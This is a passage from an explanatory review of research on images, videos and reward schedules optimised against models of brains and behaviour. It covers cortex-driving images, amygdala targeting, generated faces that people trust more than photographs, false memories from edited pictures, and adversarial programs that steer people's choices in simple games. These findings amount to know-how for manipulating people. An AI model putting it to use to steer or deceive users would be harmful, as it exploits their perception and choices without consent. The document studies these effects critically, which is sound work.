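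Let $\Delta$ be the change in activity across $n$ sites when the altered picture replaces the original, and let $\hat{u}$ be the target direction, a list of $n$ numbers giving the desired mix of increases. The intended effect and the side effect are then

$$\text{intended} = \Delta \cdot \hat{u} \qquad\qquad \text{side effect} = \frac{\|\Delta - (\Delta\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{n-1}$ makes the side effect comparable with the intended effect for any number of sites. Both are measured in standard deviations of a site's responses to ordinary photographs. A site's weakest and strongest responses to these photographs are roughly four standard deviations apart.

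The typical shift along the target direction was 2.7 units. Unwanted changes were about 1.1 units for a single image, but only a little over half a unit after averaging across images, because they pointed in different directions and partly cancelled. A simpler test targeted one site out of seven. One such site averaged 514 spikes a second, against 54 to 294 for ordinary photographs. The method did not push every site beyond its ordinary range. Another site averaged 152 spikes a second, against 27 to 164 for ordinary photographs.

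The model predicted more than this, about 4 to 10 units depending on the direction, though it ranked the directions from easy to hard fairly well. A shortfall is expected, because the search rewards the model's errors along with its correct predictions. Recording more data may not fix it. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with a simulated one built from the same network, the ratio of intended effect to side effect still fell to a fifth of the predicted value, even with as many training images as a standard image collection holds. The 2.7 figure may also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because in three of the four experiments behind it, eight of the ten target directions were the ones the model had rated easiest.

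The researchers also used the model to test whether a single fixed pattern, added to any photograph, could produce the same shift. The model predicted a net effect of about zero. They did not test this prediction on the monkeys, but it led them to compute a separate change for every photograph. This requirement would be a serious obstacle to altering what a person sees through a pair of glasses, since the program would need to know each view before the eyes reached it, but not to altering a film or a picture in a feed, where the image exists in advance. When the researchers imitated natural viewing by showing quick sequences of eight crops from a phone photograph, the shift was 2.9 units, compared with 3.2 in the usual laboratory presentation.

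Gaziv and colleagues judged the changes to be nearly imperceptible, but the monkeys did not report or choose anything, so the experiments do not show that the altered pictures looked or felt different to the animals. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this part of the brain may correspond to the same percept. If so, an image could strongly affect the cells without changing what the viewer sees. Ten sites are a tiny sample of a region with about 10 million neurons, and the researchers did not record side effects elsewhere. The measurements covered only a tenth of a second shortly after each picture appeared, so they do not show whether any effect lasted longer.

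### Tests on people in scanners

Human studies have to rely on fMRI, which averages over far more cells. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used scans of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs, and averaged eight individual encoding models into one group model. They targeted three regions of the visual cortex, which respond most to faces, bodies and written words respectively. For each region, they picked the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response out of 72,000, and synthesised another 40 images to maximise the predicted response.

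They then showed the images to six new people in a scanner. Both the selected photographs and the synthetic images produced stronger responses than images predicted to produce average ones, and the effect was larger in people whose responses the model predicted well. The synthetic images and selected photographs did about equally well in the face and body regions, but the photographs did better in the word region. The synthetic images did better only in two neighbouring regions that were not the main targets.

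Gu and colleagues then used each person's scans to build a personal model and brought the same six people back. Images synthesised for a particular person worked somewhat better in later face regions, but in the targeted face region their advantage over images made for the other participants was small enough to be due to chance. As with the handwritten digits in the previous section, personal tuning seems to help a little, but the samples are too small to say how much.

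Shinkle and Lescroart also tested their images on people, at first only two. They synthesised images for five brain regions and compared each region's response to its own images with its response to images made for the other four. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images, but the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. They then made images from the averaged models of four people and showed them to four different people. Three of the five regions again responded significantly more to their own images, so the effect does not depend on one person's quirks. However, images made for other regions are an easier comparison than the best natural photographs. A face region would respond more to a picture full of eyes than to a picture of a street, even if it responded no more to the eyes than to an ordinary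 photograph of a face.

A newer method, NeuroVolve, can target several regions at once. When Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used it to raise activity in a face region and lower activity in a region that responds to places, it produced faces on blank backgrounds. They did not show their images for the visual cortex to anyone, but scored them with a second encoding model that had not guided the search. This model usually predicted stronger responses to these images than to the best natural photographs. Using a second model is a better test than scoring the images with the model that guided the search. But both models were trained on scans of the same people and may share some errors, so a test like Gu and colleagues' is still necessary.

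*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi et al., 2026) extended the search to two-second videos. Its program builds text prompts from a menu of attributes such as subject, lighting, camera motion and type of interaction. A generator turns each prompt into an image or video, an encoding model scores the predicted brain response, and the program recombines and mutates the best 30% to make the next batch. It chooses the still image first, then searches for the best way to animate it. Movement raised the predicted response most in a motion-sensitive region and only slightly in a face region. For a region involved in social perception, the program took a still of two stacked plasticine discs and gave them face-like features and coordinated movements.

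The NEvo study did not scan anyone watching these videos. The scores are predictions from the same model that guided the search, so they are the weakest evidence in this group. For now, NEvo is best treated as a source of videos worth testing.

### Amygdala activity and felt emotion

The amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in each temporal lobe, is an obvious target for content meant to stir emotions, because it responds to threats, rewards and faces. But its activity is much harder to predict than that of the visual cortex. In *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, Jang and Kragel (2025) fitted encoding models to brain scans of 20 people watching the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer*. The input was every fifth frame, processed by a network trained to recognise the emotional content of scenes. The mean correlation between predicted and recorded activity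 was 0.046 in the amygdala and 0.217 in the early visual cortex.

A correlation of 0.046 means the model explains about 0.2% of the variation in the signal. Some of the rest is scanner noise that no model could predict, and some presumably reflects dialogue, music and plot, which a model of single frames ignores. The result was clearly above chance across the 20 people, so the model does capture some of the signal. But a search guided by such a weak model could raise the predicted activation largely by exploiting the model's errors.

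Jang and Kragel also ran the models on photographs that other people had rated for valence (how pleasant they feel) and arousal (how intense the feeling is). Predicted amygdala activity rose slightly with valence and did not follow arousal. Predicted activity in the visual cortex followed both, and more strongly. They then synthesised images for the whole amygdala and its subregions, and tested them only on the models, not on human viewers. The images for different targets were visually distinct, and most subregion models responded more to the images made for them than to the others.

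Chen and colleagues have since shown people images designed to change amygdala activity. They took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and used NeuroVolve to turn each into two versions, one meant to raise amygdala activity and one meant to lower it. The images meant to raise it mostly showed people with strong expressions, often open-mouthed smiles, while those meant to lower it showed buildings and vehicles. Six new people viewed both kinds in a scanner, along with the starting photographs and the natural photographs that had the highest and lowest predicted responses.

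The images designed to raise activity did so, compared with their starting points. Those designed to lower it showed only a tendency to do so. Neither kind differed detectably from the best natural photographs. The main analysis averaged the six people together and treated the images as the sample, so it is better evidence of whether the result would hold for new images than for new people. Chen and colleagues did not ask the participants how they felt. A smiling face can raise amygdala activity without making anyone happy, and because the amygdala responds to both pleasant and unpleasant things, its activity alone would not show whether participants felt better or worse.

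Most studies that measured feelings did not study the brain. In *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) synthesised dream-like patterns that maximise the activity of single layers in an artificial neural network, and asked 150 people to rate the patterns for valence and arousal. Patterns from some layers got higher or lower ratings than average. Hue and visual clutter predicted part of the difference in arousal, which suggests that people reacted more to colour and clutter than to anything specific to the network.

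*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that generates new images in response to feedback from the viewer. In one task the feedback was the viewer's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, and ten people rated the images as increasingly similar to one they had memorised. For emotion, though, the feedback was the participants' own ratings, which rose over ten rounds from an average of 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy. The participants knew the goals of the study, so they may have rated the pictures as more cheerful because they expected them to be. Even if the change was real, showing people more of the pictures they say they like would be expected to produce it without any access to the brain.

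In the largest test of felt emotion, *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) edited pictures to make them emotionally neutral, hoping to help people who spend too much time online. Their guide model was trained on 20,460 images with human ratings. Two of their methods adjusted colour, contrast or style. A third used an image generator to change the content, for instance by adding clothing, ageing a face or removing a person. The first two methods worked better by the guide model's scores, but when 56 people rated the results, only the third moved valence to neutral and lowered arousal without making the pictures look worse.

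The successful method then failed in a more realistic setting. In a preregistered experiment, 182 people each browsed a feed of either original, grey or edited pictures. Those who saw the edited pictures did not report detectably different feelings from those who saw the originals, and did not spend less time in the feed. An exploratory analysis found that, among people who left before time ran out, those with edited pictures left sooner, but a comparison restricted to leavers cannot show that the editing caused this. The results of the two experiments may differ because each person in the rating study saw several kinds of picture, whereas each person in the feed experiment saw only one. As with the gull chicks and their painted rods, the strength of a response may depend on the alternatives available. The feed experiment also collected only one rating per person, after a few minutes of browsing,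 and could have missed a small change.

### Predicted activity and replayed moments

If predicted brain activity were a good guide to behaviour, an editor could use it without a scanner, by running a hundred cuts of a video through an encoding model and publishing the one with the strongest predicted response. The best-known candidate is TRIBE, a model from Meta that predicts activity across the cortex from a video's images, sound and words. It won a 2025 competition among 263 teams.

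Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested TRIBE on 48 YouTube videos. For each second of the first minute, they took the root mean square of the predictions at 20,484 points on the cortex, which measures how strongly the video is predicted to drive the cortex overall. They compared the resulting curve with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows the moments viewers go back to.

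Viewers often replay openings, and predicted brain responses also tend to decline over a clip, so two unrelated curves can look alike just because both start high. To remove this effect, the researchers subtracted a smooth quadratic trend from each curve and correlated what was left. The average partial correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15. Soundtrack loudness did about as well, at 0.040. Restricting the prediction to visual, auditory or other networks, or to the cortical regions most associated with value, did not help.

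The researchers trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted cortical activity, but it did no better than a control that ignored the brain predictions and used the average replay curve of the other videos. Both reached a correlation of 0.47 when tested on videos left out of the training.

The quadratic trend was too simple to capture the shape that replay curves share, so subtracting it left part of that shape in the data, and the second model learned to reproduce what remained. When Sahu and Pandey removed position effects with a more flexible curve, the correlation dropped to 0.14, and the predictions matched the replay graphs of unrelated videos just as well, at 0.15. The model had learned roughly when people replay videos in general, but nothing about what made a moment in a particular video worth seeing again. Anyone who trains a system on replay data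 could make the same mistake and believe they had found a signal of attention in the brain.

With 48 videos, the study behind this null result cannot exclude a true correlation of around 0.1, and it covered only the first minute of each video. Its version of TRIBE predicts activity only on the surface of the cortex, so the predictions left out the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that responds to reward. Later versions may fill this gap. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026), which describes TRIBE's second version, reports above-chance predictions for some regions below the cortex. All 48 videos were also already popular, because YouTube only provides the graph for videos with enough viewers. This mainly weakens a separate test, in which predicted activity did not rank whole videos by views or likes.

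A more basic reason for doubt is that TRIBE computes its predictions from the video, so they cannot contain any information about the video that was not already in it. At best, training on brain scans teaches the model which features matter. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (2026) tests whether TRIBE's predicted activity forecasts how memorable short clips are better than the visual features from which TRIBE computes it, and finds no general advantage. Sahu and Pandey found a faint signal specific to each video in the visual features, of borderline significance, that was missing from the predicted activity. They think a model trained to predict the typical response loses the differences between people and between moments that behaviour depends on.

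### Forecasts from measured activity

Recorded brain activity has a better record of forecasting how large groups of people behave. *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) found that nucleus accumbens activity in a small group of people could forecast which crowdfunding appeals would succeed on the internet, and could replace forecasts based on the group's own choices. It also reviews earlier studies in which activity in the same region forecast song downloads two years later, the extra sales that advertisements produced, and the success of requests for small loans. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* adds the popularity of internet videos to these outcomes.

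This approach, called neuroforecasting, may have an advantage over asking people. In two experiments, Genevsky, Tong and Knutson compared forecasts for markets that were more or less demographically representative (*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, 2025). The accuracy of forecasts from behaviour depended on how representative the sample was, while forecasts from brain activity stayed significant either way. They suggest this is because early emotional reactions differ less between people than final choices do. The field is small, as *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* acknowledges, and successful forecasts are probably easier to publish than failed ones.

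These results are compatible with the failure with TRIBE. Measured activity includes a real person's reaction to the song or the appeal, which a prediction computed from the stimulus can only approximate. Most of the successes also depend on a reward region outside the cortical surface that TRIBE predicts. And they concern which of many items will do well, whereas the replay study was mainly about predicting which second of a video people would return to. The closest precedent for predicting moments within a video used the similarity between different viewers' brain responses over time. Sahu and Pandey tried to imitate it with separate encoding models for four people, and again found no relation to replays (correlation −0.04).

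Activity in the nucleus accumbens could forecast sales and still be a poor target for image synthesis. The forecasting studies recorded reactions to ordinary songs, advertisements and appeals, but did not test whether raising that activity increased sales. If the region responds because people like a song, an image that excites it in some other way may not increase sales. A company could already scan a few dozen people while they watch several finished trailers, then release the one with the strongest response. To show that synthesis improves on this, researchers would have to design images that raise measured activity more than the best ordinary images do, and then show that these images change what people choose. They have rarely managed the first step, even in the visual cortex.

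## Generated faces and edited photographs that people trust or misremember

People have trusted generated faces more than ordinary photographs and have found them more realistic. Developers trained the networks only to produce convincing portraits, so the added trust was unintended. The same realism lets an edited photograph pass as a record of an event, which can change what people remember.

A generated face might have these effects because people can't tell it from a photograph, or because it is a supernormal stimulus, exaggerating something that people take as a sign of humanity, honesty or beauty. To compare these explanations, researchers can ask people to sort a mixture of photographs and generated faces into real and generated. People should call both kinds real equally often if the faces are merely indistinguishable, but should call the generated ones real more often if those exaggerate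 a sign of humanity.

### Faces that look more human than photographs

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 with 400 photographs of real people of similar age, race, gender and appearance. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real photographs, and training continues until the second one fails. When 315 people each sorted 128 of the 800 faces as real or generated, they were right 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 223 people rated trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the generated faces averaged 4.82, about a third of a point (7.7%) higher than the real ones. Smiles don't explain the gap, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%), according to Lancaster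 University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*.

The 48.2% combines two different patterns, so it doesn't show that all the generated faces were indistinguishable from real ones. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) split the same data by the race of the face. People called 69.5% of the generated White faces human, but only 52.2% of the real White faces. For all other faces, they called 50.5% of the generated ones and 51.3% of the real ones human. When 124 new White American participants saw the White faces, they called 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones human. These participants were detecting a real difference between the two kinds of face but interpreting it backwards. Those who made the most errors on generated faces were also the most confident.

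Of the faces StyleGAN2 generated, only the White ones seemed more human than real faces. Miller and colleagues think this is because about 69% of its training photographs showed White people. The researchers had removed generated faces with obvious flaws, as a fraudster presumably would, so the result applies to the better output of a single generator.

### Closeness to the average face

The usual explanation comes from face-space theory, which holds that the mind represents each face by how it differs from an average face. Faces near the average tend to look familiar and attractive, and are easily confused with one another. A generator favours the most common features in its training pictures, so its faces may be closer to the average than most real ones.

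To test this, Miller and colleagues asked 610 people to rate the White faces on 14 qualities, without mentioning that some were generated. They rated the generated faces as more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. People in the earlier experiment had taken good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a real person, but in this set those qualities were more common in generated faces. They had correctly taken attractiveness and symmetry as signs of a generated face, but this didn't make up for their errors. A machine-learning program given only the ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so people could see the information needed to tell real faces from generated ones.

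Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, later measured averageness geometrically and found less support for the theory. They located 478 points on each of 1,200 faces and calculated how far each face was from the average real face of the same race and gender. A third of the faces were real, a third came from StyleGAN2, and a third from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. The generated faces were closer to the average by about half a standard deviation. But averageness did not predict how often people classified a face correctly in any of the 24 combinations of source, race and gender. Trust rose significantly with averageness in ten combinations and fell in one.

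Going by the mean of those 24 trends, being half a standard deviation closer to the average face would add only about 0.1 points of trust. The actual gaps were much larger. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives average ratings of 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for StyleGAN2 faces and 4.70 for Firefly faces. However, geometric measurements leave out skin, hair and lighting, and a face that measures close to average may not look average to people.

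People trusted Firefly's faces the most but found them less realistic than StyleGAN2's, so the extra trust can't come mainly from believing that a face is real. Photographic style may explain some of it, since Firefly was trained largely on stock photographs, while the real faces came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A comparison with professional portraits would be fairer.

The average-face account also explains little when the viewer already knows the person. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, report that newer systems can produce convincing pictures of familiar people. A picture closer to the average face would presumably look less like the person, so these images seem to be indistinguishable from photographs without being exaggerated.

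### Age and the anterior insula

*When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a University of Florida study, tested whether older people are more susceptible to AI-generated faces. In an fMRI scanner, 62 adults aged 18 to 37 and 94 aged 60 to 89 viewed 40 photographed faces and 40 generated by StyleGAN2, for three seconds each, then rated how likely each was to be real. After exclusions, the analysis of ratings covered 147 people and the analysis of brain activity covered 126.

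On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), the younger adults gave the photographs an average of 0.18 and the generated faces 0.43. The older adults gave the photographs almost the same average, 0.17, but gave the generated faces 1.28. Both groups therefore rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, the younger adults by 0.25 points and the older adults by 1.11.

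The researchers picked the photographs at random from a large collection but chose the generated faces by hand from a larger pool, leaving out those with obvious flaws or poor quality. This selection favours the generated faces and could explain the small gap among younger adults. It is less likely to explain the age difference, because both age groups saw faces from the same sets and gave the real ones similar ratings.

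The study also casts doubt on one version of the average-face account. GAN users often apply truncation, a setting that improves quality by drawing every face towards the middle of the generator's range. Ivory and Nightingale suspect that this makes GAN faces seem more trustworthy. Washburn and colleagues did not use truncation, and people still rated the generated faces as more real, although choosing faces by hand may have had a similar effect.

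In brain scans, the anterior insula, a region deep in the brain that responds to important or untrustworthy signals, was less active when people rated a face as more real. It was also less active for generated faces than for photographs. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* presents this as a possible reason why generated faces convince people.

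The finding fits the idea that generated faces set off a weaker warning, but it doesn't show that the weaker response causes the mistake. Familiar-looking features might separately lower insula activity and raise the rating, or the insula might respond less because the person has already decided the face is real. The insula also responds to uncertainty and to signals from the body, so researchers can't treat its activity as a simple measure of suspicion. To establish a cause, they would need to change insula activity and see whether people's judgements changed too.

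Insula activity doesn't straightforwardly explain the age difference either. The older adults' rating gap was more than four times the younger adults', but the insula response did not differ detectably between the groups. Washburn and colleagues suggest that the region may become less sensitive with age, so that it takes a larger difference in apparent realness to produce the same change in activity. Other regions may also be involved. Parts of the visual cortex responded more to generated faces than to photographs, and this difference was larger in the younger adults.

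### Faces that are more attractive than usual

The evidence for exaggeration is strongest for attractiveness. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, gave 27 image generators prompts that specified traits such as occupation, gender and ethnicity but never mentioned looks. They asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of a sample of the faces, along with photographs, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points, and generated faces were rated higher than photographs in each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. The raters could generally tell which faces were generated, so the effect probably doesn't depend on people mistaking them for photographs.

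Most of these faces still fall within the natural range, so they are not much of a supernormal stimulus. They are more attractive than faces in ordinary snapshots, but professional fashion models scored higher on average on two automated measures of attractiveness. Of the generated faces, 23% scored above the median model. The comparison with models is rough because these measures agree only moderately with people's judgments.

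Developers often tune image generators with a reward model, which predicts which images people will prefer. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) argues that attractive faces distort these predictions. Tuning could therefore make the people in generated images more attractive, even if the developer only wanted better pictures.

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether such faces affect how people judge others. In a simulated hiring task, 570 people rated job candidates, each shown with a face and written qualifications. Some participants saw eight profiles with generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive (5.75 on average, against 2.99 for the real faces they replaced). Those profiles scored only 0.16 points higher on hireability and 0.13 higher on trustworthiness, so the faces added little once people had other information. The effect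 on other candidates was similar in size. People who had seen the generated faces advanced 72.5% of a fixed set of real candidates to interview, compared with 77.4% among people who saw only real faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight. The experiment covered one job and one session, so it doesn't show whether the effect on real candidates lasts.

Unlike the faces above, those in *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images* (2021), by Michiel Spapé and colleagues, were made for particular viewers. The study is the nearest test of a preference exploit aimed at one person. Thirty people looked at GAN faces while scalp electrodes recorded their brain responses. A program used the responses to estimate which faces each person found attractive, then generated new ones with similar features. In a double-blind comparison with control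 images, the program's predictions matched people's own judgements more than 80% of the time.

This result is better than those from personalised digits or from images tuned to one person's brain regions. The brain recordings may not have been needed, though, since people can simply say which faces they like. The new faces beat the control images, but this doesn't show that they were more attractive than the best photographs would have been. A face that someone is content to like isn't an exploit, although it could become one if a fraudster used it to persuade them to hand over money. The experiment didn't test whether attraction to the faces changed any decision.

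### Training and labels

Training can help people spot generated faces, though results vary. Nightingale and Farid taught 219 people about common flaws and told them after each face whether they were right, but accuracy reached only 59.0%. Dawel, George and colleagues describe training on specific flaws as largely ineffective in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026). They instead taught people to use overall impressions, including symmetry, proportion, attractiveness and memorability. According to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the best performers became nearly perfect, and a Canadian team replicated the improvement.

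Rendering errors may still help people detect generated faces. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* describes a study in which five minutes of training on these errors greatly improved detection. The studies may disagree because such training helps only when the test images contain errors. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a short training programme that was still effective 20 days later.

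Dawel and colleagues have so far shown that their method works on StyleGAN faces, but *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that clues from older GANs may not apply to newer generators. Miller and colleagues worry that people could become overconfident as the clues they learned go out of date. Someone who has learned to distrust symmetrical, attractive faces may also start to doubt real people who have them.

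This training teaches people to interpret an impression differently, much as they can learn to distrust how long a line with fins looks. It doesn't show that a generated face stops looking trustworthy once the viewer knows it is generated. The ratings of Firefly's faces suggest that it may still look trustworthy, because those faces looked less realistic and still earned the most trust.

Labels might change the impression more directly, but the evidence is mixed. *Deepfake smiles matter less* (Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues, 2023) showed 30 people real portraits and told them that some were fake. Smiles looked less positive when people believed they were fake. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) recorded the brain responses of 30 people to real and generated faces with true labels, false labels or none. Labels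 drew early attention, and false ones produced a later response linked to re-evaluation, but a signal associated with emotional engagement did not change. Neither study establishes whether a label removes the extra trust in generated faces.

Labels can also do harm. In Eiserbeck and colleagues' experiment, a false label made a genuine smile seem less warm. Mitrevska and colleagues cite research finding that when disputed content carried warnings, items without one gained credibility.

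### False memories from edited pictures

An edited photograph can mislead people without exaggerating anything if they take it for a record of what happened. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024) gives the example of someone who uses AI to make a photograph look happier, forgets the edit, and later remembers the event that way. In a second example, a phone automatically removes bystanders from a picture that turns out to matter in a criminal case, and the phone's owner gives false testimony.

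Their experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Everyone looked at a set of original images and then did an unrelated task. The control group next saw the same images again, while the others saw AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. When the researchers tested people's memory of the originals, the last group had the highest rate of false memories, 2.05 times that of the control group. It also had the most confidence in its false memories, at 1.19 times the control group's level. In October 2026, *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence* (Leong, 2026) presented the study as recent, although the paper dates from September 2024.

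A doubling is a large effect, but a misleading question can have an effect of about the same size. In 1978, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed people slides of a car at a road sign, then asked a question that mentioned either the correct sign or a different one. When people later chose between two slides, 75% of those asked about the correct sign picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those asked about the wrong one. The misleading question raised the error rate from 25% to 59%, or about 2.4 times. In both experiments the comparison group had received an accurate reminder, but the tasks were too different for us to tell from the ratios which influence is stronger. A fair test would give one group an edited picture and another a sentence containing the same false detail, which the MIT experiment did not do.

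The result for video has a similar problem. A video made from an edited picture contains both the edit and movement that the AI invented, so it may have misled people because it was more vivid or because more of it was false.

Psychologists have also long disputed whether misleading information replaces the original memory or competes with it. Someone in the MIT experiment might have remembered both versions of a picture and forgotten which came first. A reminder that the second version was edited could then help them recover the right answer. If the original memory is gone, a warning can make them less confident but can't restore the missing detail.

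Miller and colleagues cite a study in which people who had learned that memory is unreliable were better at resisting misinformation. The four MIT conditions did not include a warning or label, so it is unknown whether one would help with edited images. Knowing about an edit when it is made may not be enough, since the person in the example of the happier photograph made the change themselves and still came to remember the event wrongly. Some people might welcome that for a family holiday, but a witness would not. If the software saved the original with the edited copy, either of them could check it.

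## Reward sequences that steer people's choices

The searches described so far were for a single effective picture or video. A program that hands out points or money can search for an effective sequence of rewards, adjusting each one to what the person has just done. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to do this and tested it on people in three simple games. They call the program an adversary, although they trained one version to make a game fair.

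### Practice on a simulated chooser

An adversary needs far more practice games than volunteers could play, so the researchers first built a stand-in for the volunteers. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes events in order and carries forward a summary of what has happened. After each trial the network receives the person's choice, the reward and whatever is now on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next action. Training minimises

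$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

Here $a^n_t$ is the action that person $n$ took on trial $t$, $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability the network gave it, and $\Theta$ is the network's adjustable settings. The loss falls as the network gives higher probabilities to the actions people took. Dezfouli and colleagues used tiny networks, with ten cells for the first game, eight for the second and three for the third.

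In the second stage, they froze the stand-in and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program by trial and error to raise a score. This is the same general search method, applied to a sequence instead of an image and limited by the rules of the game instead of a pixel budget. Because the score covers the whole game, the adversary can learn to give away a reward now if doing so raises its score many trials later. When a real person plays, the stand-in no longer makes choices. In two of the games, it tracks the person's choices and passes its running summary to the adversary.

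A stand-in for people can predict their next choice well and still be useless for training an adversary. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which evaluates a general model of human choice called Centaur, gives the example of a model that repeats its last choice with a fixed probability. This model predicts people reasonably well, but its choices don't look human when it plays a whole game by itself. Rewards have no effect on it, so an adversary could learn nothing from it about how rewards affect people. Dezfouli and colleagues also point out that an adversary may push the stand-in into situations missing from its training data, where its predictions could be poor.

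### Equal rewards on two options

The first game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it paid a cent, but not what the other option would have paid. The designer wants the player to favour one option, the target, and must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option.

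Under this rule, always picking the target wins 25 cents, and so does always picking the other option. If the target paid more often, a preference for it would show only that people choose the option that pays more. Because the totals are equal, any steering has to come from when the rewards appear. There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ ways to schedule them in advance, and an adversary that reacts to the player has even more freedom.

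Dezfouli and colleagues trained the stand-in on existing data from 484 people. The adversary scored a point whenever a player chose the target. It then played against 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. There was no control group, so the 50% baseline is an assumption based on the equal totals. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the stand-in, so some of its success did not carry over to people.

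The ten trials below, invented for illustration, show how this can work. The target is the left option, and each side carries four rewards.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on left | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Reward on right | – | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes | – |
| Player picks | left | right | left | left | left | right | left | left | left | left |
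| Player wins | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The player has won four of eight tries on the left and neither of two on the right. Preferring the left is sensible given these results, but they are unrepresentative because all the rewards on the right fell on turns when the player chose the left.

In simulated games, the trained adversary used much the same tactics. It often began with a run of rewards on the target, then rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later while keeping the player on the target. Once the player had settled there, the adversary assigned the other option's rewards to trials where the player was choosing the target and would not see them. If the player switched, it briefly increased the rewards on the target. One simulated player tended to try the other option, win nothing and go straight back, so the adversary placed the other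 option's reward on the trial just after each try.

A person can write such a rule without a neural network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry in Dan and Loewenstein's competition. The program rewarded every second pick of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and broke off the pattern whenever the player tried the other side. It placed the other side's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, or left them until the end. The 262 people who played against it picked the target 69.8% of the time. The two results come from separate groups, so they can't be used to rank the programs, but they don't suggest that the trained adversary beats a good handwritten rule. Adapting to the player seems to help, since the same team's best fixed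 schedule reached only about 64%, according to *Behind RaCaS*, their account of the contest.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people were drawn to the regular pattern itself. Their experiment can't separate the pattern's effect from the effect of hiding rewards, because the program used both.

Being steered cost the players very little. Against the hand-written rule they won about 25 cents on average, which is what tossing a coin would earn. Those who split their choices fairly evenly won 28 cents, and the rest won 24.6. The bias may not have caused even that gap, because a player who happened on the rewards left for the end would earn more and look less biased. Since the players were trying to collect as much as they could, the steering may count as an exploit, though a mild one.

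Steering also depends on correctly modeling how the person chooses. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard model in which the chooser keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. It got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the model standing in for people only 58.1%. The adversary trained for people got Q-learners to choose the target 55.2% of the time. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, an adaptive schedule built for the wrong model reached 52%, while simply putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last reached 55%.

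### Badly timed stop signals

The second game tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On each of 350 trials, a player sees a shape and must press the space bar for the common "go" shape but not for the rare "no-go" shape. The adversary was meant to cause as many mistakes as possible by changing only the order of the trials, 90% of which had to be "go". It received no information about how the player was doing, so it had to find an order that would cause mistakes in people generally.

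The stand-in learned from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. The 139 people who then faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, 23% more than the 9.5 made when the order was random. The random-order average is a better baseline than the 50% assumed in the first game because it comes from real people. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which may have hidden some of the effect if the adversary pushed a few people past that limit.

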